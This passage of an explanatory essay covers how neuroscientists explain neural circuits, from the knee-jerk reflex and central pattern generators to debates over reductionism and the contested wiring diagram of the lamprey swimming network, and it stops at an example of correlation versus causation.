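# Understanding a neural circuit: wiring diagrams, causes and correlations

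## Neurons, circuits and what it means to explain behaviour

A neural circuit, or network, is a group of neurons (nerve cells) whose connections and joint activity produce a particular output, such as a breath, a step or a knee jerk. Since the 1950s, when physiologists learned to record from inside single cells, they have studied many small circuits by mapping the cells and connections, recording the activity, silencing or stimulating individual parts, and building models. Afterwards, they often claim to understand the circuit or to have found the cause of a behaviour. The strength of such a claim depends on both the experiments and what counts as an explanation, and neuroscientists still disagree about the latter.

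Much of the work assumes that the properties of molecules and cells explain what a nervous system does. *Neurobiological reduction* (Parker, 2022) traces this assumption to the late nineteenth century. David Parker, a physiologist at Cambridge, has elsewhere tested it with the example of a walk. Muscles contract because filaments of two proteins, actin and myosin, slide past each other, a process biologists understand well. These proteins are plainly involved in a walk, but hardly anyone would accept them as the explanation for it, even though it is harder to say exactly what is missing.

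### Neurons and reflexes

A neuron collects signals on its branches and cell body and sends its own along a fibre called the axon. Each outgoing signal is a spike, or action potential, a jump in the voltage across the cell's membrane that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels down the axon. A given neuron's spikes are all much alike, but their timing and frequency vary. The axon meets other cells at synapses, where a spike usually releases a chemical. This chemical makes the receiving cell more likely to fire at an excitatory synapse and less likely to fire at an inhibitory one.

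The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* sets out a common simplification, in which a neuron adds up its inputs after multiplying each one by the strength of its synapse:

total input = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the rate of spikes arriving on the first line and w₁ is the strength of its synapse, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits. Suppose an excitatory line of strength 1 brings 20 spikes a second and an inhibitory line of strength −1.5 brings 10. The total is (1 × 20) + (−1.5 × 10) = 5, so the cell fires weakly or not at all.

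Real neurons do more than add up their inputs. In *Central pattern generators and the control of rhythmic movements*, Marder and Bucher (2001) describe cells that fire in bursts without any input, and cells that keep firing long after a brief excitation. Other cells fire when inhibition ends, and many fire more slowly as a constant excitation continues (spike-frequency adaptation). A wiring diagram shows none of these properties.

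Sensory neurons respond to events such as light or the stretching of a muscle, motor neurons drive muscle, and interneurons connect other neurons to each other. Some reflexes don't need interneurons. When a doctor taps the tendon below the knee, the tap stretches the thigh muscle, and sensory fibres in the muscle fire. In the spinal cord these fibres connect directly to motor neurons, with no cell in between, so the connection is called monosynaptic. The motor neurons fire, the thigh muscle contracts and the leg kicks. In *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, the neurologist John Krakauer offered this reflex to the podcast host Jim Rutt as a model of a satisfying explanation, because one can draw the diagram on a whiteboard and see how the reflex works.

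### Where a rhythm comes from

Walking is a repeated movement, unlike the knee jerk. Charles Sherrington, who dominated the study of movement in the early twentieth century, thought that walking was a chain of reflexes in which each movement stimulates the sense organs and so triggers the next. In 1911 Thomas Graham Brown, then working in Sherrington's laboratory in Liverpool, did an experiment that should have settled the matter. Calabrese and Marder (2026) recount the experiment in *Blue plaque review series*.

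Graham Brown cut the nerve roots that carry sensation from a cat's hind legs into the spinal cord. In one hind leg he left only two muscles working, one that flexes the ankle and one that extends it, and he tied their cut tendons to levers that recorded their movements on a turning drum. Then he cut through the spinal cord just above the part that serves the hind legs. The ankle flexed and stayed flexed for a while. Then the two muscles began to alternate, in almost the same rhythm as in animals stepping with their sensory nerves intact, and finally the ankle settled into extension. No sensation from the legs could have timed those steps, so the rhythm came from the cord. Graham Brown proposed that sensation instead adjusts each movement to the ground.

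His contemporaries mostly ignored this. The idea returned in 1961 with Donald Wilson's work on locusts. Wilson had set out to show that the wing's sense organs were critical to the rhythm of flight, but when he removed the sensory input from the wings, wind on the head still set off coordinated wingbeats, though slower ones than in normal flight. Biologists now call this kind of circuit, which can produce a rhythmic motor pattern without rhythmic input, a central pattern generator. It may still need input to start or keep going, as long as that input does not set the rhythm.

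Graham Brown also suggested what such a circuit might look like. Two groups of neurons in the spinal cord, which he called half-centres, would inhibit each other, with one driving the flexors and the other the extensors. This explains why the two do not fire together, but not why they take turns. Graham Brown saw that with mutual inhibition alone, whichever half-centre fired first could stay active indefinitely.

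A turn can end when the active side tires and its inhibition fades, allowing the silent side to start firing. Physiologists call this release. A turn can also end by escape, in which the silent side starts firing despite the inhibition, while the other side is still active. Some neurons have a current that inhibition switches on and that slowly pushes the cell back towards firing, which is one thing that makes escape possible.

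Calabrese and Marder describe experiments in which physiologists built a half-centre pair from two neurons in the nerve centre that controls a crab's stomach. Neither cell fired on its own. A computer read their voltages, calculated the current that an inhibitory synapse from each cell would have produced in the other, and injected it, along with an artificial version of the current that helps a cell escape inhibition. The two cells began to fire in alternating bursts. When the experimenters shifted the voltage at which the artificial synapses came on, the pair switched between escape and release but kept alternating. A wiring diagram would show the same two mutually inhibiting cells in both cases, even though a different mechanism ends each burst. Finding mutual inhibition in an animal therefore suggests that the cells could alternate, but doesn't show what makes them do so.

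Much of what physiologists know about pattern generators comes from nervous systems in a dish. They remove the spinal cord or another part of the nervous system, keep it alive in salt solution and record from the stumps of the motor nerves. If the rhythm there resembles the one that would drive real movement, they call it fictive locomotion. This is strong evidence that the rhythm has a central origin, because no limbs or sense organs remain, but using it as a stand-in for behaviour takes some care. Marder and Bucher point out that many such preparations stay silent until the experimenter adds a chemical that the brain would normally supply, so silence does not prove that a pattern generator is absent. A rhythm can also be hard to interpret, because animals breathe, gasp, sigh and cough with many of the same muscles. Researchers who record a rhythm from a slice of the breathing centres have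 had trouble agreeing on which of these it represents.

### A standard for explaining a circuit

By the 1970s physiologists had a fair idea of what a full account of a circuit should contain. The standard goes back to Theodore Bullock in 1976, Allen Selverston in 1980 and Peter Getting in 1989, and it has four steps:

1. Identify the cells that take part.
2. Identify the direct connections between them.
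3. Measure the properties of the cells and synapses: how readily each cell fires, how strong each connection is, how both change with use.
4. Build a model from these measurements and check that it reproduces what the real system does.

The first three steps produce an inventory. Only the fourth step tests whether that inventory is enough, and the test is fair only if the modeller has not adjusted the missing values until the output looked right.

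In *Are central pattern generators understandable?*, Selverston (1980) doubted that the techniques of the time would ever give a complete understanding of any but the simplest pattern generators, mainly because nobody could be sure of having found all the interneurons. He added that the data were too sparse to test a specific model, so people made up explanations after the fact, which usually turned out to be wrong. He blamed experimenters for this more than modellers. By 2010, he wrote in *Invertebrate central pattern generator circuits*, a reasonable number of invertebrate circuits had yielded enough detail for a mechanistic explanation. Calabrese and Marder (2026) say that the pattern generator for vertebrate locomotion still eludes researchers, although they count the swimming network of the lamprey, an eel-like fish, among the best understood.

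Part of the difficulty is the number of possible connections. A circuit of n cells has n(n − 1) possible one-way connections between different cells, which makes 90 for ten cells and 999,000 for a thousand. Most of these will not exist, but researchers have to find out which ones do, and each real connection has its own strength and its own way of changing with use. Physiologists therefore turned to worms, leeches, crabs and sea slugs, which have few neurons, often large ones that an experimenter can find again in the next animal. They first called these "simple systems", but after some experience they changed "simple" to "simpler".

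### What people mean by "understand"

Whether someone who completes all four steps understands the circuit depends on what "understand" means. The word has several meanings, and the muscle proteins show how much they can differ.

A person could know how to describe, predict, control and simulate the workings of leg muscles without knowing why the left leg swings forward as the right one takes the weight. Biologists can describe in fine detail what actin and myosin do during a stride. Given the spikes that reach a muscle, a good model of its proteins will predict the force. A drug that stopped myosin from working would stop the walk. In principle, a computer could simulate every filament in both legs if it were given the right signals from the nerves. But those signals already contain the alternating pattern, so the simulation doesn't explain it. Explaining the pattern requires finding what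 in the nervous system makes the two sides take turns.

Scientists differ on which of these they require for understanding. Yuste (2015) argues that a successful model should quantitatively predict the animal's behaviour or mental state, or at least the system's future activity, and suggests that a good model might also help in designing treatments. Yuste's mentor David Tank set a stricter standard, that anyone who truly understands a circuit should be able to build it. In *Does modern neuroscience really help us understand behavior?*, Kim and Lopes associate the first standard with physicists, who want predictive mathematics, and the second with engineers, who want to build. They add that nobody yet understands the brain by either standard.

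A sceptic might say that Tank's test is strict but not conclusive, because someone could patiently copy a circuit piece by piece and learn little about why it works. The work on crab neurons makes a better case for building circuits to understand them. The experimenters chose which ingredients to add, and they learned something because they could change one and watch the mechanism switch from escape to release.

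Behaviour can also have reasons that lie outside the nervous system. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates, in prison awaiting execution, mocks the idea that his bones and sinews explain why he is sitting there. He says he is there because Athens condemned him and he thought it right not to run away. Likewise, a person may walk across a room because a telephone is ringing, which no study of the spinal cord would reveal. Circuit researchers usually have the more modest aim of explaining why a particular pattern of activity arises in particular cells, and it is fair to judge their work by that aim.

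### How far down an explanation should go

Hardly anyone in this debate doubts that behaviour depends on cells and molecules. The biologist Ernst Mayr, whose distinctions Parker borrows, called this constitutive reduction and considered it the least controversial kind. He thought explanatory reduction, the view that knowledge of the parts explains the whole, was more debatable. The strongest claim is that one whole theory can replace another, so that psychology, for example, becomes a branch of physiology.

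Many of the participants share a view of causes developed by the philosopher James Woodward. On this view, explaining an outcome means showing which interventions would change it, and how. The relationship must also be invariant, meaning that it holds across some range of changes. Actin and myosin clearly meet these criteria as causes of a step, because weakening the myosin weakens the step. But on the same view, they do not explain why a person walks instead of hopping. That depends on the timing of the motor neurons, since the proteins do the same thing in both movements.

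John Bickle, a philosopher of neuroscience, makes the strongest claim for the low levels, arguing that molecular and cellular findings already explain some forms of cognition directly. Bickle cites laboratory practice, in which researchers intervene on a molecule or a cell, measure a change in behaviour and, when the link proves systematic, treat the behaviour as explained. In 2009, Bickle and the neuroscientist Alcino Silva set out four requirements for such an explanation. The molecular process should correlate strongly with the behaviour, reducing the process should impair the behaviour, increasing it should bring on the behaviour, and the result should fit with what else is known.

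Parker's example challenges the four conditions, because actin and myosin meet all of them. Their activity closely tracks movement, blocking them stops it, and triggering the right pattern of interactions between them moves the limb. Their role in movement is also consistent with the rest of muscle biology. If meeting the conditions were enough to explain a behaviour, these two proteins would explain walking.

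Parker argues that the example looks silly only because we already know that muscle proteins only supply the force. Nobody has the same background knowledge about a molecule that affects memory, so the same four results could be just as uninformative there. A component has causal relevance if changing it changes the output. Its causal role is what it does in producing the output. The four conditions are good evidence of causal relevance, but relevance alone does not reveal a component's causal role.

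A defender of Bickle could reply that no reductionist would stop at the muscle. The same kind of experiment can move upstream to the molecules in motor neurons, then to those in interneurons, until the chain is complete. That seems right, but a complete chain would include a great deal about which cells inhibit which and in what order they fire, and this pattern distinguishes a walk from a hop. Generality is also a problem, because two people's strides, or one person's on different days, will not use the same filaments in the same arrangement. An account at that level of detail would be enormously long and would still miss what the strides have in common.

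For the philosophers Carl Craver and William Bechtel, an explanation describes a mechanism by giving its parts, what they do, and how they are organised so that together they produce something none of them produces alone. Mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms. Craver's standard example is the spike, which involves the cell, the difference in charge across its membrane and the proteins that let ions through. Changing the density of those proteins alters the spike, so they are causally relevant, but the explanation needs the cell too. In the walk, actin and myosin work inside the muscle, motor neurons control the muscle, and a pattern generator controls the motor neurons, and on this view no level counts as the real one. Craver calls the result a "mosaic unity", and Bechtel is content to call it mechanistic reduction. They differ from Bickle over whether the lowest level they reach has any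 special authority, though the difference can look slight in practice because both sides respect the same experiments.

### Whether behaviour has to come first

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues accept that interventions establish causes but deny that knowing the causes amounts to understanding. They argue that researchers must first analyse the behaviour itself through careful experiments, and only then look for the neurons involved.

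Krakauer and colleagues draw on David Marr, a vision scientist who distinguished three levels for studying a system that processes information. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level concerns the rules or steps it uses to solve the problem. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. In walking, the problem is to move a body over the ground without falling, the rules determine when each leg should swing and when it should bear weight, and the implementation includes neurons, muscles and, at the molecular scale, actin and myosin. Marr thought it was much harder to work out the rules from the parts than from the problem. He compared it to trying to understand bird flight by studying feathers, and Krakauer and colleagues add that bats fly without feathers.

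When researchers find that silencing a circuit abolishes a behaviour, they tend to write that the circuit "underlies", "mediates" or "is involved in" the behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues call these filler verbs. Such verbs seem to explain the behaviour but only restate the experimental result.

In Parkinson's disease, for example, the loss of cells that make the chemical dopamine slows patients' movements, and drugs that raise dopamine partly reverse this. The causal evidence is solid, but it doesn't explain why less dopamine should slow movement. Pietro Mazzoni and colleagues studied patients' movements in 2007 and concluded that they weigh the effort of moving fast differently, and so have less implicit motivation to do it. Experimenters then designed similar tasks for mice and found cells whose activity correlates with the vigour of movement, and suppressing those cells reduces vigour.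 Without the human study, the mouse experiments would only have identified another circuit involved in movement.

I think the barn owl is the strongest example that critics of reductionism give. It finds prey in the dark by comparing when a sound reaches each ear.

 

In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed how a brain could locate a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. In his scheme, signals from the two ears travel towards each other past a row of cells, and the length of each signal's path varies from cell to cell. Each cell fires only when both signals arrive together. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, so the signals meet at a cell whose path from the left ear is long enough to cancel the head start. Which cell fires therefore indicates where the sound came from. Physiologists later looked for these delay lines and coincidence detectors in the owl's brain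 and largely found them. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that any amount of recording and staining would have revealed the scheme if nobody had thought of it first.

Gerbils face the same problem as owls but solve it with a different algorithm in a different circuit. Researchers had to study the gerbil's neurons to discover this, because analysing the task, which is the same for both animals, could not have revealed the difference. So researchers can study behaviour to narrow down the candidate algorithms, and study the circuit to find out which one the animal uses. Krakauer and colleagues accept that each kind of study can inform the other, though they want the behavioural work to come first in most cases.

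Benjamin Bell, commenting on the article by Kim and Lopes, objected that much of neuroscience, including sleep research, already starts from a carefully studied behaviour and then perturbs the brain. Danbee Kim answered that such experiments treat the circuit as fixed, whereas a nervous system changes in response to the perturbation. This answer concerns how to interpret the experiments and doesn't refute Bell's description of the field.

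Krakauer accepts that a circuit diagram can explain some behaviour, and gives the knee jerk as an example. But Krakauer doubts that the method extends to much more complex abilities, and in the conversation with Rutt asked what diagram of neurons could possibly show why someone understands the word "justice". Walking falls somewhere between the two. A cat with a severed spinal cord can still step with its hind legs on a treadmill, but balancing, crossing rough ground and changing from a walk to a run all require more of the nervous system. If a diagram of neurons can explain anything more complicated than a reflex, a rhythm that persists in an isolated spinal cord is a good candidate.

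## Mapping cells and connections: the lamprey swimming network

Lampreys diverged from other vertebrates more than 550 million years ago. The 2023 review *Brainstem neural mechanisms controlling locomotion with special reference to basal vertebrates* notes that their nervous system still has much the same layout as a mammal's, with far fewer neurons. In the 1980s physiologists proposed a diagram of the spinal circuit that makes the lamprey swim, and many in the field came to treat it as the first detailed account of how a vertebrate's nervous system generates movement. Some connections in the diagram have been measured, but others are reasonable guesses, and the two can look alike.

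### Why the lamprey, and how to make a spinal cord swim

Sten Grillner, the neurophysiologist most closely associated with the lamprey, began with mammals. Grillner's group had found that a mammal's spinal cord can coordinate stepping without sensory input, and wanted to know what inside the cord produces the rhythm. Grillner told the Convergent Science Network podcast that finding this out in a mammal didn't seem feasible at the time, so the group looked for the simplest animal that still had a vertebrate's nervous system. They tried the dogfish, whose spinal cord was awkward to work with. They also considered amphioxus, a small relative of the vertebrates, but its cord is only a twentieth of a millimetre across.

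The lamprey's cord suits the work much better. *Spinal Cord of Lamprey* (Buchanan, 2002) describes it as a transparent ribbon about 0.3 millimetres thick, with roughly 100 segments, each containing about 1,000 nerve cells. An experimenter can see many of the cells under a microscope and steer an electrode into them. The cord keeps working for several days outside the body in a cool salt solution.

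A typical experiment uses 10 to 20 segments of spinal cord, a strip a few centimetres long. The experimenter pins it down and records from the ventral roots, the bundles through which the motor neurons' axons leave the cord. The strip does very little on its own. In 1980 Poon showed that a cord with some muscle still attached made swimming movements when an excitatory chemical was added, such as glutamate, which many neurons use as a transmitter. The same year, Cohen and Wallén showed that the rhythm appears in the ventral roots even with no muscle attached. Many laboratories now use NMDA, which acts on one type of glutamate receptor.

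In this rhythm, bursts of spikes alternate between the left and right roots, and each burst lasts about 35–40% of the cycle. Each segment starts its burst about 1% of a cycle later than the segment in front of it, which is a delay of 5 milliseconds at two cycles a second. Over 100 segments the delays add up to one cycle, so the body would carry one full wave from head to tail. A swimming lamprey's body does carry about one wave over a wide range of speeds, and this match is the main reason for accepting the isolated cord's rhythm as fictive swimming.

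Two or three segments from any part of the cord are enough to produce the alternation, so physiologists have looked for a small circuit that repeats along the cord.

### The classical scheme

Physiologists have not been able to identify the same spinal neuron in different lampreys, as they can in some invertebrates, because cell positions vary between segments and between animals. Instead, they sort the cells into classes by size, by the path of the axon and by whether they excite or inhibit their targets, so each symbol in the diagram stands for many neurons.

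To choose which classes belonged in the circuit, physiologists recorded from inside cells during fictive swimming. Buchanan (2001), in *Contributions of Identifiable Neurons and Neuron Classes to Lamprey Vertebrate Neurobiology*, reviews the results. In several classes the voltage swings by 5 to 15 millivolts in every cycle. In the cells that sense touch on the skin, and in a set of giant interneurons that relay this information towards the brain, it hardly moves. From the classes that did swing, Buchanan and Grillner proposed a core circuit in 1987 with three kinds of interneuron:

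| Class | Course of the axon | Part in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory interneurons | Stays on the same side, mostly short | Excite motor neurons and the other two classes |
| Crossing inhibitory interneurons | Crosses the midline, then runs towards the tail | Inhibit motor neurons and interneurons on the opposite side |
| Lateral interneurons | Stays on the same side, can reach the tail | Inhibit the crossing interneurons on their own side |

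During swimming, steady excitation from the brain or from the chemical in the bath pushes both sides towards firing. In this example, the left side fires first. Its excitatory interneurons drive the left motor neurons, and the muscles on the left contract. Meanwhile, its crossing interneurons silence the right side, including the right crossing interneurons that would otherwise inhibit the left. The left lateral interneurons also fire, inhibiting the left crossing interneurons until they stop. The right side, no longer inhibited, responds to the steady excitation, starts to fire and silences the left. The same sequence then repeats with the sides exchanged.

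This is a pair of half-centres that switches by release, with the lateral interneurons ending each turn.

Some evidence fits this account well. Most cells on one side reach their peak voltage near the middle of the motor burst, but the crossing interneurons peak near its beginning, as expected if the lateral interneurons cut their activity short. In *Locomotion in a Lower Vertebrate*, Buchanan also connected identical model cells according to the known pattern, and they oscillated with the same timing relationships as the real cells.

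Choosing the three classes nevertheless took some judgement. Buchanan and Grillner left out a group of excitatory cells that cross the midline, because these are only weakly active during swimming. They also left out the small inhibitory interneurons on each side, which made up only about 1% of the cells that experimenters sampled at random. Buchanan later pointed out that this figure could be too low. Experimenters had recognised these cells by their effect on motor neurons, so they would have missed most of them if the cells mainly inhibit other interneurons.

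Early experimenters sent spikes backwards up the motor axons and saw no change in the rhythm of neighbouring roots, so they treated motor neurons as a passive output. In 1998 Buchanan and colleagues reported connections from motor neurons back to the swimming network, which reopened the question of whether motor neurons belong in the circuit.

### How to show that a connection is direct

A line in such a diagram should stand for a monosynaptic connection. The standard test is a paired recording. The experimenter puts a fine glass electrode into each of two cells, injects current into one to make it fire, and records the voltage of the other. If the second cell responds to each spike, the two are connected, though possibly through a third cell.

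Physiologists use timing to tell a direct connection between two cells from an indirect one. In an indirect connection, a third cell between them takes a variable amount of time to reach its firing threshold and occasionally fails to fire. For the lamprey map, experimenters counted a connection as direct if the response followed stimulation at 10 spikes a second with a constant interval and a synaptic delay of about 2 milliseconds at 8°C.

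Passing this test makes a direct connection likely but doesn't prove it. An indirect connection could also pass if the cell in between responds strongly and promptly, especially if an electrical junction, which adds almost no delay, joins that cell to the first. A direct connection could fail if its transmitter release is unreliable. Berry and Pentreath's 1976 paper covers the criteria for distinguishing direct from indirect transmission. Parker and Srivastava cite it in *Dynamic systems approaches and levels of analysis in the nervous system* (2013), where they warn that researchers still treat correlated timing as proof of direct connections.

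Researchers who work on leeches and snails often add another check for direct connections by raising the concentrations of calcium and magnesium in the bath, which makes all the cells harder to fire. An indirect pathway then tends to fail because the intermediate cell doesn't fire, while a direct synapse keeps working. A connection that still works is therefore more likely to be direct, but this isn't certain because a strong enough input will still fire the intermediate cell.

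Even a thorough test of one pair of cells shows only how those two are connected. In the lamprey diagram, a line between two classes means that some pairs of cells are connected, and Buchanan estimates that only about 10–15% are. The wiring may be that sparse, or a class may contain several kinds of cell that nobody has learned to distinguish, each connecting mainly to particular partners. In that case, the diagram has merged several circuits into one.

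It isn't feasible to settle this by testing every pair of cells. A segment's 1,000 cells have 999,000 possible one-way connections between them. A paired recording can test both directions, so a full survey would need 499,500 pairs, which would take about 137 years at ten pairs a day, every day. The strip of cord lasts only days, and the experimenter couldn't tell which cells in the next animal matched those already tested.

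Parker and Srivastava say this kind of detailed analysis is practical for at most a few tens of components. They cite a 2012 review by the neuroscientist Christof Koch for the two obstacles, the "tyranny of numbers" (too many components) and the "curse of dimensionality" (too many interactions). The only practical way around them with electrodes is to sample from classes, and the analysis then depends on how good the samples are.

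### What recordings between interneurons found

For a long time, experimenters had the weakest evidence about connections between interneurons, which are supposed to generate the rhythm. Most studies paired an interneuron with a motor neuron, because a motor neuron is easy to confirm from its spikes in the nearby ventral root. Holding electrodes in two interneurons at once is difficult, as many are only around a hundredth of a millimetre across.

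Jia and Parker (2016), in *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity at Interneuronal Synapses Could Sculpt Rhythmic Motor Patterns*, tried to fill this gap. They first identified an interneuron by its direct effect on a second cell. They then moved the electrode from the second cell to search one or two segments closer to the head for a neuron that connected to the interneuron. They also placed electrodes over the cord about ten segments closer to the tail. If a cell's spikes never arrived there, its axon was probably short, so the cell was unlikely to be one of the large crossing or lateral interneurons of the classical scheme.

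They made each sending cell fire five spikes in a row, at 5, 10 and 20 spikes a second, and compared the fifth response with the first. The table combines their new recordings with earlier ones. Negative values mean inhibition.

| Connection | Pairs | Mean size (mV) | Commonest change by the fifth spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitatory interneuron to excitatory interneuron | 33 | 0.93 | Weaker (27 of 33) |
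| Excitatory interneuron to small inhibitory interneuron, same side | 12 | 2.9 | Stronger (11 of 12) |
| Small inhibitory interneuron to excitatory interneuron, same side | 15 | −0.97 | Stronger (11 of 15) |
| Small inhibitory interneuron to motor neuron, same side | 95 | −1.16 | Weaker (45 of 92), but stronger in 35 |
| Small excitatory crossing interneuron to motor neuron | 47 | 2.2 | Weaker (27 of 32) |
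| Small inhibitory crossing interneuron to motor neuron | 17 | −1.9 | None (14 of 17) |

Before this work, researchers had recorded only four connections between excitatory interneurons. Everyone who described how these cells excite each other, including modellers, was relying on those pairs.

The changes during a train of spikes suggest a mechanism for ending a burst that is missing from the classical diagram. Between excitatory interneurons, the fifth response was 75–80% of the first. At 20 spikes a second, the excitation reaching the small inhibitory cells grew to 187% of its starting size, and the inhibition they send back grew to 145%. So as a burst continues, the excitatory cells excite each other less and receive more inhibition. This could end the burst without the lateral interneurons. Buchanan and Grillner had left these small inhibitory cells out of their core circuit.

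However, Jia and Parker made all these measurements in silent networks. During swimming, so many inputs reach a cell at once that an experimenter cannot pick out a single connection, and nobody knows whether the synapses behave the same way then. An interneuron also usually fires at most five spikes in one swimming cycle, and Buchanan reports that most fire two or fewer. Jia and Parker answer that much of the change had already happened by the second spike.

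Jia and Parker also looked for an effect on the swimming rhythm. With less calcium in the bath, the synapses they tested weakened less during a train, and fictive swimming slowed. More calcium had the opposite effects. The effect on swimming persisted in half a cord with inhibition blocked, which should leave little besides the connections among excitatory cells and from them to motor neurons. This fits the idea that bursts end partly because excitation weakens. But calcium affects every synapse and also alters the size of the first response, so they don't claim to have shown a direct link.

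Pairs of excitatory cells that excite each other would help a group of cells keep itself active, but Jia and Parker found none among the 33. They suggest that excitation may instead pass forward through layers of cells, with any feedback taking a longer route.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small sample. If each possible connection existed independently with a probability of 5%, Jia and Parker's tentative estimate, there would be about one two-way pair for every 33 one-way connections on average. At 10%, a sample of 33 connected pairs would still contain no two-way pair about one time in six. The absence becomes hard to attribute to chance only at around 20%, where it would occur about 2% of the time. The recordings are therefore evidence against a densely interconnected group of excitatory cells, as Jia and Parker say, but they don't rule out a modest number of cells exciting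 each other directly.

### Whether the network is characterised

Parker published with Grillner on lamprey synapses in the 1990s and has since become a persistent critic of the claim that the lamprey swimming network is known. In *Complexities and uncertainties of neuronal network function*, Parker (2005) argues that researchers have close to complete information about the cells, connections and functional properties of only a few networks. Jia and Parker say that Grillner presents the lamprey network as fully characterised, that others often cite this claim, and that the literature doesn't support it.

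They mainly challenge the role of the large crossing and lateral interneurons, which the classical scheme puts in every segment. Carl Rovainen, who first described many of the lamprey's spinal neurons, had already questioned whether either class works at the level of single segments, and Buchanan had raised doubts about the crossing cells. Both researchers thought that the large cells might coordinate distant segments, while smaller cells of similar kinds act within each one.

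The numbers of lateral interneurons support this. Buchanan gives a total of about 100 per animal, or roughly one per segment counting both sides, and they are clearly recognisable only in the front half of the cord. Yet two or three segments taken from any level of the cord can produce the rhythm. Unless some smaller cell does the same job, the scheme has no way to end a burst in much of the animal.

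The smaller cells are the obvious candidates, but their wiring is mostly unknown. By 2016, the only connections experimenters had shown from the small crossing interneurons were to motor neurons on the opposite side. For the two sides of the cord to alternate, some crossing cells must connect to the interneurons on the opposite side. In the classical scheme, the large crossing cells inhibit the excitatory interneurons there. Jia and Parker say that this link lacks the experimental support claimed for it, and Buchanan's 2001 review had listed it as based on indirect evidence.

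A 2005 review that Grillner co-wrote put the share of connected pairs among excitatory interneurons at about 10%. Jia and Parker could find neither a reference for the figure nor an account of how anyone had obtained it. The only recordings published by then were from the four pairs, in a paper that mentions no such ratio. The figure may turn out to be about right, but it shows how readers can mistake an estimate for a measurement once it appears in a circuit description.

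Grillner's statements about how well the network is understood vary in strength. In *Mechanisms of Rhythm Generation in a Spinal Locomotor Network*, Cangiano and Grillner (2005) call the lamprey a model system in which it has been possible to work out connectivity and cellular mechanisms. In a 2021 review, *The CPGs for Limbed Locomotion* (CPGs are central pattern generators), Grillner describes the circuit for alternation within a segment as "in principle understood" in the lamprey, the zebrafish and the tadpole. In a summary submitted to an online encyclopaedia, Grillner wrote "well understood". In the podcast interview, Grillner spoke of taking perhaps five years to reach "a reasonable understanding" of how bursts arise, and then refining it.

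"In principle understood" is easier to defend than "fully characterised", because someone can know the kind of mechanism at work without having measured every link. But the mechanism Grillner has in mind is no longer the one in the classical scheme. In the interview he described excitatory interneurons that interact to generate the bursts, helped by currents in their own membranes, with inhibition coordinating the two sides. Cangiano and Grillner similarly report that half a segment can produce bursts without inhibition, but this conclusion depends on disputed experiments with split cords.

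The wiring diagram is nearly the same in both accounts, but the explanation depends on different connections. The essential ones in the 1987 version were those of the crossing and lateral interneurons, while in the later version they are those among the excitatory interneurons. When Cangiano and Grillner made their claim about connectivity, experimenters had recorded these excitatory connections in only four pairs of cells. The claim was too strong for that evidence, whether or not the mechanism is right.

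Buchanan's view matters because he was one of the two researchers who drew up the original scheme and had no obvious reason to disparage it. In a 2001 review, he called the understanding of the swimming rhythm "far from complete" and noted that nobody had been able to test the role of the lateral interneurons selectively. A year later, he described the large number of cells, and the difficulty of even classifying them with confidence, as a major limitation. He thus largely agreed with the scheme's critic about the state of the evidence, but he still regarded the circuit as a workable proposal, worth testing because it consists of real cell classes with demonstrated connections.

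Researchers outside this small group tend to leave out the caveats. Seven weeks after Jia and Parker's paper, the same journal published a review by Daghfous, Green and colleagues (2016), *Sensory Activation of Command Cells for Locomotion and Modulatory Mechanisms*, which calls the lamprey's swimming network "well characterized" and cites the 1987 paper. The review is mainly about how touch and smell set off swimming, so it needed only a serviceable summary of the spinal circuit. But the 1987 paper is a proposal for three classes of cell, published long before anyone had recorded most of the connections in Jia and Parker's table.

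### Additions to the map

Most later work has complicated the diagram. Buchanan (2011), in *Flexibility in the Patterning and Control of Axial Locomotor Networks in Lamprey*, reported that the motor neurons for the upper and lower parts of the body wall don't always burst together. During fictive swimming, pairs of motor neurons serving the same level of the body wall share more of their fast synaptic input than pairs serving different levels. Buchanan suggested that each side of the cord may contain at least two burst generators, one for the upper muscles and one for the lower, instead of the single generator in the classical scheme. The coupling between them could weaken when the animal needs to manoeuvre.

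Anatomists have also looked for the cells by their chemistry. *The Glutamatergic Neurons in the Spinal Cord of the Sea Lamprey* (2012) describes small cells at the side of the grey matter that carry the markers of glutamate release, and says they may correspond to the excitatory interneurons of the swimming circuit. A stain can show which transmitter a cell uses but not which cells it contacts. *Elimination of Left-Right Reciprocal Coupling in the Adult Lamprey Spinal Cord* (2017) describes strong mutual inhibition and weaker mutual excitation between the two sides, and attributes "at least part" of the inhibition to the crossing interneurons. Buchanan and Grillner had left crossing excitation out of their core circuit.

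The strongest new evidence about excitatory interneurons comes from the zebrafish. *The CPGs for Limbed Locomotion* draws on work by Abdeljabbar El Manira's laboratory, which found three subtypes of these cells, connected to slow, intermediate and fast motor neurons. Cells of the slow subtype need the least drive from the brain to start firing. They excite each other and tend to oscillate by themselves when excited. As the drive increases, the intermediate cells start firing, followed by the fast ones.

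This supports the kind of mechanism Grillner proposes, in which excitatory cells generate the bursts together. It also gives a reason to doubt that the lamprey's excitatory interneurons form a single class, as the diagram shows. Those cells vary greatly in size and electrical properties, and if they too fall into subtypes, an experimenter who samples them at random will often test pairs that are unlikely to be connected. Researchers would have to check whether the lamprey shares the zebrafish wiring, and the lamprey lacks the genetic markers that would make this easy. Grillner told the Convergent Science Network that the lamprey was the right choice at the time, but that someone starting today would probably choose the zebrafish.

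## Telling causes from correlates by recording, silencing and stimulating

Buchanan and Grillner chose the cells for their lamprey diagram mainly because each cell's voltage rose and fell with the swimming rhythm. A cell can do this without helping to produce the rhythm, for instance if the real rhythm generator drives it. To find out whether a cell contributes, an experimenter has to change its activity and watch the output. This gives better evidence than recording alone, but it can still mislead, because a change in one cell spreads to the cells it connects to and then to others.

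### Cells that fire together

Suppose a hidden cell, z, excites two other cells, x and y, which have no connection with each other. Each of the two also receives random input of its own, e₁ and e₂:

x = z + e₁

y = z + e₂

Let z, e₁ and e₂ be independent, each with a variance of 1. Then x and y each have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1 because they share only z. Their correlation is 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5. Someone who sees x rise 2 units above its average should expect y to be about 1 unit above its own. But if an experimenter forces x up by 2 units with an electrode, y doesn't change, because no connection runs from x to y.

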